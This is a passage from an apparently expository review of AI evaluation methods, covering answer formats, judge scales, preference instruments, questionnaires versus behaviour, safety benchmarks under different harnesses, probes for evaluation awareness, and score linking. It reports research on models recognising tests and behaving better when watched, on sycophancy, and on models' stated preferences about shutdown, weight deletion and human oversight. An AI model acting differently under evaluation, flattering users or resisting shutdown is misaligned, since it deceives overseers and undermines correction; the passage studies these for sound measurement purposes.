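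Evaluators now usually let the model write a response and then use a program to find the letter it chose. A newer approach leaves out the options and has a second model compare the written answer with the key. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this approach against the others on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check reliably. They treated that program's marks for Qwen2.5-7B's written answers as the truth. The table shows how well each scoring method agreed with those marks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

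| Rule | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Probability of the option text (cloze) | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matches the answer to the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matches the answer to the key | 0.98 |

Two scoring methods can give similar overall accuracy without agreeing on individual answers. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but its agreement with the true marks was only 0.43 because it marked different questions as right.

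The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The judges and matchers marked the same written answers as the checking program, but for multiple choice the model had to answer again from a different prompt. Some disagreement would therefore arise even if both formats tested the same ability. But in 85% of the disagreements, the multiple-choice answer was marked right and the written answer was wrong, so the options helped.

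The options in a multiple-choice question can contain clues to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU where guessing among ten options would give 10%. A model that also sees the question may not use these clues.

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, whose written answers a program can't easily check, people marked answers from four leading models against the answer key. When recent models did the same marking, they agreed with people about as closely as two people agreed with each other. Models that judged without the key did worse, and at least 80% of the strongest ones' mistakes were accepting a wrong answer.

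### Does the order change without the options?

Chandak and colleagues found that the ranking of 17 models changed when the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. Several smaller commercial models, such as GPT-4o mini, moved up, while Meta's Llama-4 Scout fell sharply on GPQA Diamond. Some of the changes were statistically significant. However, the researchers had to drop more than half the questions, which either made sense only with the options or had several correct answers. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics, so the new ranking may not hold for other subjects.

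*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that six chatbots with web search ranked in the same order whether or not they were given answer options. The questions were about that day's BBC news. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on which of three models graded the answers. The drop ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers, though no human checked them.

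Multiple-choice options can lead a model to the correct answer even when its own calculation is slightly off. In one question, GPT-5 was asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. It calculated about 6.05 per 100 people (6,050 per 100,000) and chose the nearest option, 6,240 per 100,000, which was correct. Without the options, it would probably have given its own figure, which a grader might have rejected.

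The two studies may differ because Suzgun and colleagues compared only six systems, and their scores were far apart. Scores in the main study ranged from 69% to almost 96%, so even an 11-point difference in the models' losses need not change their order. Another possible reason is that finding the right article mattered more than reasoning about it, and a good search helps in both formats.

Agreement also depends on the dataset. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compares how models rank on questions about images (VQA) with and without answer options. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on a second and 0.09 on a third. If no models tied, about 17%, 24% and 45% of model pairs changed order. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that sharing a format makes two benchmarks rank models more alike. Multiple choice may be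 good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor basis for ranking models of similar ability by how well they answer in their own words.

### The scale given to a judge

Essays, advice and other open-ended answers often have no key, so a judge model gives each answer a number. Evaluators convert scores to a common scale with a simple formula:

converted score = 100 × (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

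Converting scores from one scale to another assumes that a judge who gives 4 out of 5 would also give 8 out of 10. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this assumption on 13 scales. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini answered six benchmarks and then graded its own answers on every scale, using the same criteria. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its average score, converted to a 100-point scale, was 97.4 when it graded from 0 to 5, but 93.3 when it graded from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. On an unusual scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the average was 89.9.

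Scores for individual answers varied more between scales than the averages did. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores on other scales differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points. With two more benchmarks included, the figure was 19.9% for tasks that call for judgement and 11.8% for those with checkable answers. Ordinary variation in the judge may explain some of this, but the averages on some scales changed too much for it to explain all of it.

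The judge's tendency to give certain numbers explains the most extreme results. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers, apparently treating it as the top mark. The formula converts 7.0 to 80, while the most common mark on the 0-to-5 scale was 5, which converts to 100. After the judge was told to give the highest mark to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of mathematics scores that differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, that share only fell from 97.1% to 71.6%.

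Few evaluators would choose such a scale, so the 4-point gap between 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 matters more in practice. The main results come from one model's answers, so they don't show whether the scale would change how two models rank. Much of the shift may cancel out if every model gets the same judge and scale, but not if one developer uses a 5-point scale and another a 10-point scale. The shift also depends on the judge. When Kim and colleagues compared the 0-to-5 scale with the 0.74-to-1.48 scale, 5.3% of the scores given by Qwen3.7-Plus moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of those given by Llama-3.1-8B.

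A finer scale doesn't guarantee finer judgements either. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) asked four models to rate each multiple-choice option separately from 0 to 100 and took the highest-rated option as the answer. Most of the models gave ratings in multiples of 5, which produced many ties. On MMLU, the rule for breaking ties decided whether the answer was right on 4.9% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The method also failed on options such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge without seeing the others.

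### Unreadable answers and wrong answers

A *parsing failure* occurs when a model gives the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. Suzgun and colleagues retried badly formatted answers up to three times, but 137 of the 12,600 answers in their main study still contained the right information in a form they couldn't score. These failures made up about 1% of the answers and 9.2% of the errors.

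Hanna and Feng's experiment shows how such failures can hide a difference between models. In one test, each model saw the options but answered in its own words, so its answer then had to be matched to an option. When a language model did the matching, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 73.3% on MMLU and Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.1%. When a program matched answers by looking for the same words or similar meanings, the scores were 59.2% and 59.0%. Much of Qwen's drop came from answers the program couldn't match to any option.

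Evaluators can detect parsing problems by reporting two accuracies, as Hanna and Feng do. One counts unreadable answers as wrong, and the other leaves them out. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are readable and 60 are right, it scores 60% by the first measure and 75% by the second. A large gap points to a parsing problem, but the 75% may overstate the model's accuracy if its unreadable answers were mostly to hard questions.

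A more reliable check is to mark the original answers again with a better matcher or by hand. The answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the marking. If people agree with the marks in both formats, but the model still chooses the right option on questions where it writes a wrong answer, the formats are testing different things. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and some models depend on the options more than others. Neither check would have caught the fault that affected LLaMA, because the fault changed the model's input and the answers looked normal. The best way to find that kind of error is to run the same model through a second program.

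### The same items under every rule

Researchers could test which scoring rules rank models reliably by applying all of them to the same questions and comparing the results with expert marks. Chandak and colleagues have published suitable questions, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond, that two people judged clear enough to answer without options. The study could use a dozen open models, including some of similar ability, because option probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models. Each model would answer the questions several times with options and several times without, and judges would grade the written answers with and without the answer key and on more than one scale.

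Two subject experts would then mark the same set of written answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They should also check the answer key for mistakes. Chandak and colleagues' markers often lacked the specialist knowledge to do more than compare answers with the key, so a mistake in the key would have counted against a model that answered correctly.

For each rule, the researchers would count the pairs of models that it ranks in a different order from the experts, and compare that count with the number of pairs that switch order when the same rule is run again. If multiple choice differs from the experts on no more pairs than switch in a rerun, evaluators can keep using it to rank models. If it differs on more, even after the researchers correct the parsing failures, evaluators will have to decide whether to measure how well models choose answers or how well they write them.

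Marking would be the main expense. Twelve models would produce 7,428 written answers in one run. Chandak and colleagues' markers spent more than a minute per answer, so having two experts mark every answer would take at least about 250 hours in total.

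## Do different instruments agree on preferences, traits and safety?

When two ability scores disagree, evaluators can check the answers against a key or look for a method that gets better performance. They can't do either with preferences, because there is no answer key for how much a model minds being shut down, and a stronger preference isn't a better score. Evaluators mostly have to check whether different instruments give the same result (convergent validity), so agreement matters more as evidence for preferences than for ability.

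Economists have the same problem when they ask people what a cleaner river is worth, because there is no market price to check the answers against. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies economists' methods to language models. Besides comparing instruments, economists check whether answers change as theory predicts. For example, support for a policy should fall as its cost rises. They also compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay, but language models make no payments to compare.

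Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey on water quality and asked them to advise a household how to vote on clean-up policies at ten tax levels. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household earned $75,000. Yet when asked for the most a household earning $100,000 should pay, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. A tendency to choose yes could explain the mismatch, but Alexander and Kling haven't yet swapped the order of the options to check.

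The two newest models passed every theoretical test that could be scored, but their average valuations for the $75,000 household were about four and six times those of the people in the original survey. A model could pass these tests by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income, so passing shows that its answers are coherent but not that they are right.

### Five ways to ask what a model prefers

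Earlier studies of models' preferences reached conflicting conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues found coherent preferences, especially in larger models, while Mikaelson and colleagues found them in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tested. The studies used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell what caused the disagreement.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of memory between conversations, repetitive work and human oversight. Hung asked eight models about each outcome in five prompt formats, five times each:

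- **Forced choice.** The model chooses between two described outcomes, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a value for each outcome.
- **Numerical ramp.** The model collects points, but one option also brings the outcome. Its intensity rises in numbered steps until the model gives up the points.
- **Verbal ramp.** This works the same way, with the intensity described in words.
- **Exchange rate.** The model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.
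- **Self-prediction.** The model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose.

Because the formats produce different kinds of numbers, Hung rescaled the scores for each combination of model and format. The analysis therefore compares each model's profile across the 15 outcomes and ignores its overall level. Using generalizability theory, Hung calculated:

instrument dependence = σ²(model×instrument×outcome) / [σ²(model×outcome) + σ²(model×instrument×outcome)]

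The estimated variance was 0.0279 for differences between models that persisted across all the instruments (model×outcome) and 0.1963 for differences that changed with the instrument (the three-way variance). Excluding variation between repeats, 87.6% of the variance separating the models' profiles therefore depended on the instrument.

Imprecise instruments would appear to disagree somewhat even if they all measured the same preferences. To find out how much, Hung simulated 200 studies in which each model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its answers in every format. Instrument dependence averaged 27.8% in these simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%, all far below the real result of 87.6%.

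The generalizability coefficient estimates how well a profile would hold up with a new set of instruments:

coefficient = σ²(model×outcome) / [σ²(model×outcome) + σ²(model×instrument×outcome)/instruments + σ²(residual)/(instruments×repeats)]

Hung's coefficient was 0.348 with five instruments and five repeats. With one of each, it would be 0.051. Doubling the repeats from five to ten would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

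That projection assumes new instruments would differ about as much as these five do, but some of the five are nearly duplicates. Hung averaged the profiles over all eight models and found a correlation of 0.99 between forced choice and self-prediction, and 0.86 between the two ramps. Forced choice had almost no correlation with the numerical ramp (0.01) and a negative one with the verbal ramp (−0.29). The negative correlation could come from a mistake in the verbal ramp, since Hung had to write new wording for its favourable outcomes. The main result doesn't depend on the verbal ramp, because dropping any one instrument left the dependence between 81.3% and 93.4%.

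The 87.6% is also a share of a fairly small amount of variance. The five models in the main analysis had similar profiles when Hung averaged over the instruments, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. Preferences common to all the models and instruments accounted for 17.9% of the total variance, and lasting differences between models for only 2.7%. The result therefore means that a single instrument is a poor guide to how these models differ, not that the prompt determines 87.6% of what a model reports.

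### The models and outcomes that dropped out

The analysis needs a score for every combination, so Hung had to leave out three of the eight models. Hermes, an open model from Nous Research, gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the scored questions and often ran out of tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers to 63.3% and refused 18.4%. Every exchange rate it gave was exactly zero, so its answers couldn't show which outcomes it preferred. Llama 3.1 gave usable answers to 91.1%, but its scores were also incomplete.

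Hung's estimate doesn't cover Claude or any other Anthropic model. This gap matters because Anthropic has promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. The refusals also depended on the format, and the exchange-rate questions produced the most.

Some outcomes gave much more consistent results than others. The coefficient for human oversight was 0.894, so differences between the models' ratings of it largely held across formats. The coefficients for criticism and for the properties of a successor model were 0.769 and 0.746. For weight deletion, memory loss, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing conversation, the coefficient was zero. This means Hung detected no consistent differences between the models. They might all be indifferent to weight deletion, or all object to it equally.

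Hung did this work as an independent researcher during a short research sprint run with Apart Research. The sprint ended before Hung could build a planned format that put choices inside a task with costs and rewards. All the questions were in one language, and the fully scored data covered only five models. The result is a strong reason not to rely on one prompt format, but the exact percentages and the figure of 38 instruments need confirming in a larger replication.

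### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

A questionnaire can give consistent results without measuring the trait it is named after. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. The answers were consistent enough across repeats to identify which model had given them, but the profiles changed with the language and the prompt. Across all models, 13.32% of the questions produced no usable answer, but the rate was 37.81% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.94% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. If evaluators score only the answered questions, they may be comparing models on different parts of a questionnaire.

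Questionnaires that are supposed to measure different traits may also agree because they pick up the same answering habits. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy and well-being. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in their scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claimed to have human experiences, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and partly its tendency to give socially desirable answers.

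To test whether questionnaires predict behaviour, evaluators need to observe the behaviour separately. Earlier comparisons mostly used questionnaires designed for people, so a mismatch between answers and behaviour could have meant that human traits don't describe models well. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, and a statistical analysis grouped many of the questions into five traits.

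The models then responded to 20 ordinary user prompts five times each, producing 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three judge models rated all of them, except those from their own developers' models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
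| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The questionnaire barely predicted how people rated the models. The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings would lower any correlation, but Contreras estimates that the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

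The instruments disagree most clearly on guardedness. People and judge models largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't match those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity may be an exception, although its correlation of 0.40 is uncertain (interval −0.18 to 0.70). Models that described themselves as verbose didn't reliably write more words. With only 25 models, the average across traits is better evidence than the result for any one trait.

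The responsiveness scores suggest a problem with using judge models to validate questionnaires. The questionnaire's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so an evaluator who had only the judges' ratings might conclude that the questionnaire worked. The difference between the correlations was just statistically significant (p = 0.042) in a single test with no correction for the study's other comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

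The type of question also affected how models ranked. Contreras wrote direct statements and short scenarios about the same behaviours, and the model rankings from the two question types had an average correlation of −0.067.

### Safety scores in four harnesses

Safety benchmarks usually have a scoring key, but it records a judgement about how a model ought to behave. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether a model's scores on such benchmarks change with the harness. The six models were Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2.

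The first benchmark, BBQ, tests for bias. The second, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The third tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user's opinions. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

Gringras ran the benchmarks in four harnesses and analysed 60,112 responses. The simplest harness sent each question directly to the model. ReAct let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and a multi-agent harness had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The map-reduce harness split each question into smaller tasks, sent them to the model in separate calls and combined the results.

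The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1.

Much of the map-reduce effect may come from lost answer options. When the harness split a multiple-choice question into smaller tasks, those tasks usually left out the options. Gringras restored them for 200 questions, and four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, while Llama 4 recovered none. The restored version also included an added instruction to consider the options, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of losing them.

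The average effect of map-reduce hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy benchmark, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so no single correction for the harness could make both scores comparable with the direct ones.

Gringras also gave five models 70 sycophancy questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table shows how often the models resisted agreeing with the user.

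| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points on multiple-choice questions and trailed it by 15 on open-ended ones. The order of DeepSeek and Mistral also reversed. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the reversals could come from the format, the scoring or both.

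Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient across the harnesses and benchmarks to check whether one overall safety score would rank models reliably. The coefficient was 0.251, but its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from useless to very dependable. Only five models had complete data, and other reasonable analyses gave coefficients from 0 to 0.58.

A low coefficient wouldn't necessarily mean the instruments were poor, either. The largest share of the variance, about 59%, came from different models doing well on different benchmarks. A model can avoid social bias and still flatter its users, so the benchmarks may be measuring different parts of safety. The reversal on the sycophancy questions is better evidence of disagreement between instruments, because the questions were the same.

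Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, which could have affected that model's results. Excluding the model reduced the map-reduce effect from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Measurements from inside a model

Researchers can also try to measure a property from a model's internal activity rather than from what it writes. One such property is *evaluation awareness*, or whether the model recognises that it is being tested. If it does, it might behave better in the test than in ordinary use.

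As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers take one set of prompts that announce a test and another that look like ordinary use. They average the activations for each set and subtract:

probe direction = average activation(test prompts) − average activation(ordinary prompts)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for test prompts and (1, 1) for ordinary prompts. Their difference, (2, 0), would be the probe direction. To score a new prompt, researchers multiply its activation by the direction, number by number, and add the results. An activation of (2.5, 4) would score 5, and (1, 4) would score 2, so the first prompt looks more like a test.

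Researchers then calculate the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A chance of 0.5 means the direction doesn't separate the two kinds of prompt. They repeat this for every layer and report the largest distance from 0.5 as the model's evaluation-awareness score.

The method doesn't specify how to word the prompts that produce the direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which made 36 wordings, and kept the task inside each prompt the same. Noël used the wordings to measure four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

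Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Most of the problem was an interaction between model and wording, meaning that the order of the models changed with the wording. A study with one wording and one sample of test items would have a generalizability coefficient of 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited wordings could raise it to 0.541.

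The wording determined whether larger models appeared more aware of tests. Three of the wordings gave correlations of 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 between score and model size. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 wordings and negative for the other 15. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and Noël could produce either one by choosing the wording.

Noël compared the directions themselves using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.9995 between directions from the same wording but different tasks, and 0.37 between directions from different wordings. The directions therefore had something in common, but most of each one was specific to its wording.

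Another flaw is that the "test" prompts used for scoring are multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary ones are real user requests. A program that only counted words could separate them almost perfectly (0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), so a probe could do well by detecting the format rather than awareness of a test. Noël also built directions with scrambled labels, which should carry no information about testing, but their scores reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for the same models.

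The 0.8% comes from four models in one family, so it isn't a precise estimate for models in general. The models' scores were also close together after Noël averaged over the wordings, which leaves little variance for the choice of model to explain. When Noël added two other model families, the coefficient for a single wording ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, well below 0.80.

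### Poor instruments or no stable property?

Instruments could disagree because they measure a real property badly, or because the model has no stable property of that kind and each instrument produces its own answer. Both explanations predict low coefficients, so another study that only shows disagreement won't distinguish between them.

For traits such as guardedness, the evidence suggests that the questionnaire is a poor instrument. Contreras found that people and judge models largely agreed about which models behaved cautiously, so the models did differ, at least on the 20 prompts used, but the questionnaire did not detect the difference. Evaluators who want to know how guarded a model is should rate its behaviour.

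Preferences are harder to settle because researchers can't observe them as directly. An instrument can miss an effect because it isn't sensitive enough, so a good experiment includes a *positive control*, something that should produce an effect if the test works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) included one in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, which tests whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer.

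Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average, so the preferences were coherent within this format. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Each model was told that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low.

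Judge models preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance. As a positive control, Zhou and Ackerman urged the models doing the work to do well, and judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The test could therefore detect better work, but the promised outcomes didn't produce it.

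This is evidence against treating the stated preferences as general goals. It doesn't show that the models have no preferences, because a preference doesn't have to affect effort. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both.

A better test would give the model a real choice between outcomes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that some studies claim to observe a model's actual preferences but only give it a more detailed hypothetical dilemma. These studies compare two kinds of stated preference. If a model repeatedly gave up something in a real task to get the outcome it had chosen in a questionnaire, that would be much stronger evidence that the preference exists outside the questionnaire.

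The available answers also matter, because a forced choice makes a model pick an outcome even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares forced choices with a version that also lets models answer that they have no preference or that it depends. If a model usually gave one of these answers for the outcomes on which Hung's formats disagreed, the formats probably disagreed because the model had no fixed preference about those outcomes. If it kept choosing the same outcome despite having a neutral option, researchers would have more reason to attribute the disagreement to the formats.

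Researchers could also test the instruments on models with known preferences, by training copies of an open model to favour or avoid particular outcomes and then measuring the copies in all five of Hung's formats, none of which would be used in the training. This would check an assumption in Hung's simulation, which gave every model fixed preferences and assumed that each format would detect them. If the formats detected the trained preferences but still disagreed about ordinary models, the ordinary models probably lacked stable preferences on those outcomes. If the formats failed on the trained copies too, the instruments would be the more likely problem, provided that a separate test of behaviour showed that the training had worked.

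A model's preferences might also be stable within each setting but differ between settings. Hung cites work by Trhlik and colleagues in which changing a model's deployment context changed its exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47. To detect this, researchers would have to vary the setting and the prompt format separately. If the formats agreed within each setting but the preferences changed between settings, the instruments would be working, but it would be a mistake to give the model a single score.

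Noël's results show that the usual probe score for evaluation awareness is a poor way to compare models, but they don't show whether models represent being in a test. Researchers could investigate that by changing a model's activations along a probe direction while it works. If directions from many different wordings all made the model behave as it does in a test, and scrambled directions didn't, the probes would probably be detecting something real. If each wording's direction had a different effect, there would be little reason to think the probes measured the same property.

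## Can scores from different methods be put on one scale?

Exam boards often have to compare students who sat different versions of a test. If one version was harder, the board works out by how much and adjusts the marks. An evaluator with one model's score from OpenHands and another's from mini-SWE-agent would like to make the same kind of adjustment.

No adjustment is necessary if the two methods have *measurement invariance*, which means that

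P(score | ability, method) = P(score | ability)

The left side is the chance of each score for a model of a given ability tested by a given method. If the two sides are equal, equally able models have the same distribution of scores under every method. A weaker version requires only the same average score, so scores could vary more under one method than under another.

Harnesses often fail to meet even the weaker version. A conversion formula can correct for a method that adds the same amount to every model's score, or an amount that changes steadily with ability, but not for a method that gives only certain models an advantage.

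### How exam boards link two tests

*Linking* means converting scores from one test to the scale of another. One way is to give both tests to the same people, so that any overall difference in their scores comes from the tests. Another is to give the tests to different groups but include some of the same questions in both. The shared questions show how much the groups differ in ability, and testers attribute the rest of the difference in scores to the tests.

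Running the same models in two harnesses works well for linking scores, because a model can repeat a benchmark without getting tired or remembering the first attempt. It is less useful to link scores through shared questions, because a new harness can change how a model handles every task, including the shared ones.

Scores from any two tests can be linked with a conversion table, but the conversion may be meaningless. A school could convert spelling marks into running speeds, for example, but nobody would accept one in place of the other. Testing specialists treat linked scores as interchangeable only if both tests measure the same thing, are equally reliable, and the same conversion works for every group of test-takers.

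Reliability matters because a noisy test gives weak models a better chance of passing. Suppose a buyer accepts any model that scores at least 70%, and one model's true score is 65%. If chance moves scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the model passes less than 1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it passes 16% of the time.

The change from paper to computer testing shows why the conversion has to work for every group. In 2015 and 2016, some Massachusetts pupils took a state exam on paper and others took it online. Ben Backes and James Cowan (2019), in *Is the Pen Mightier Than the Keyboard?*, compared their results after allowing for earlier achievement. In the first year, online pupils scored about 0.10 standard deviations lower in mathematics and 0.25 lower in English. The English penalty would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 40th.

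The state could have added the penalty back to the online scores, but the first year's correction would have been too generous in the second year. By then the penalty had shrunk, though not disappeared, probably because pupils and schools had got used to the online test. Models that have trained in a harness may have a similar advantage over models that haven't, and would then need a different conversion.

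### A third model tests the line

Suppose an evaluator runs models A and B under two methods and draws a straight line through their scores:

method 2 score = 18 + 0.8 × method 1 score

The line fits both models exactly because a line can pass through any two points. The evaluator then tests model C, whose developer trained it to work with method 2. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Method 1 | Method 2 | Predicted for method 2 |
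|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 66% | 66% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 58% |

If the evaluator had tested C only under method 2, the line would have converted its 70% to 65% under method 1, which is higher than B's score. C actually scores 50% under method 1, ten points below B. Fitting the line to A and C instead wouldn't help, because it would then predict 90% for B under method 2.

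The results were similar for the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each scored 8.5 points higher in the full harness than in the minimal one. Adding 8.5 points to GLM-5.1's minimal-harness score predicts 61.0% in the full harness, but it scored 65.5%. The difference is only nine successes in 200 attempts, so chance may explain part of it. The adjustment may not be constant even for a single model, since GPT-6 Astra's gap between two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses ranged from 36 to 80 points.

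If models' scores on two harnesses correlate at *r*, a straight line can predict at most *r*² of the variance in one harness's scores from the other's. Based on Hardy and colleagues' estimates of inter-scaffold reliability, that limit is about 73% on CORE-Bench Hard and 2% on Online Mind2Web.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The most ambitious attempt at a common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They adapt item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams, but use each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions:

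score(*m*, *b*) = σ(slope(*b*) × [capability(*m*) − difficulty(*b*)]), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

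The benchmarks are linked through common test-takers. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and included only models with scores on more than three benchmarks. Solving the formula for capability on benchmark 1 and putting the result into the formula for benchmark 2 gives the conversion between them:

log-odds(score 2) = (slope 2 ÷ slope 1) × log-odds(score 1) + slope 2 × (difficulty 1 − difficulty 2)

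This is the same straight line on the log-odds scale for every model. It therefore fails in the same way as the line through A and B if one model has an unusual advantage on either benchmark.

The formula fits quite well overall. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explains 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 it explains 81%. But some of the errors vary by developer. Several Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

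Epoch AI also supports the single scale, citing a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It cautions that including models released years apart raises the correlations, because almost any benchmark ranks those models in a similar order. A scale can therefore show that GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4 without being precise enough to separate two models released in the same month.

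### Where the harness goes in Epoch AI's scale

The formula has no term for the testing method. Epoch AI used consistent set-ups for the benchmarks it ran itself, but most of the scores in the paper came from other organisations, which generally didn't use the same harness for every model. Ho and colleagues excluded agents built specially for one benchmark, and when a model had scores from several settings, they used the highest score.

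If every model ran a benchmark in the same helpful harness, the formula would rate that benchmark as easier, and the models' estimated capabilities would change little. But if only some models had the helpful harness, the formula would give those models higher capability estimates.

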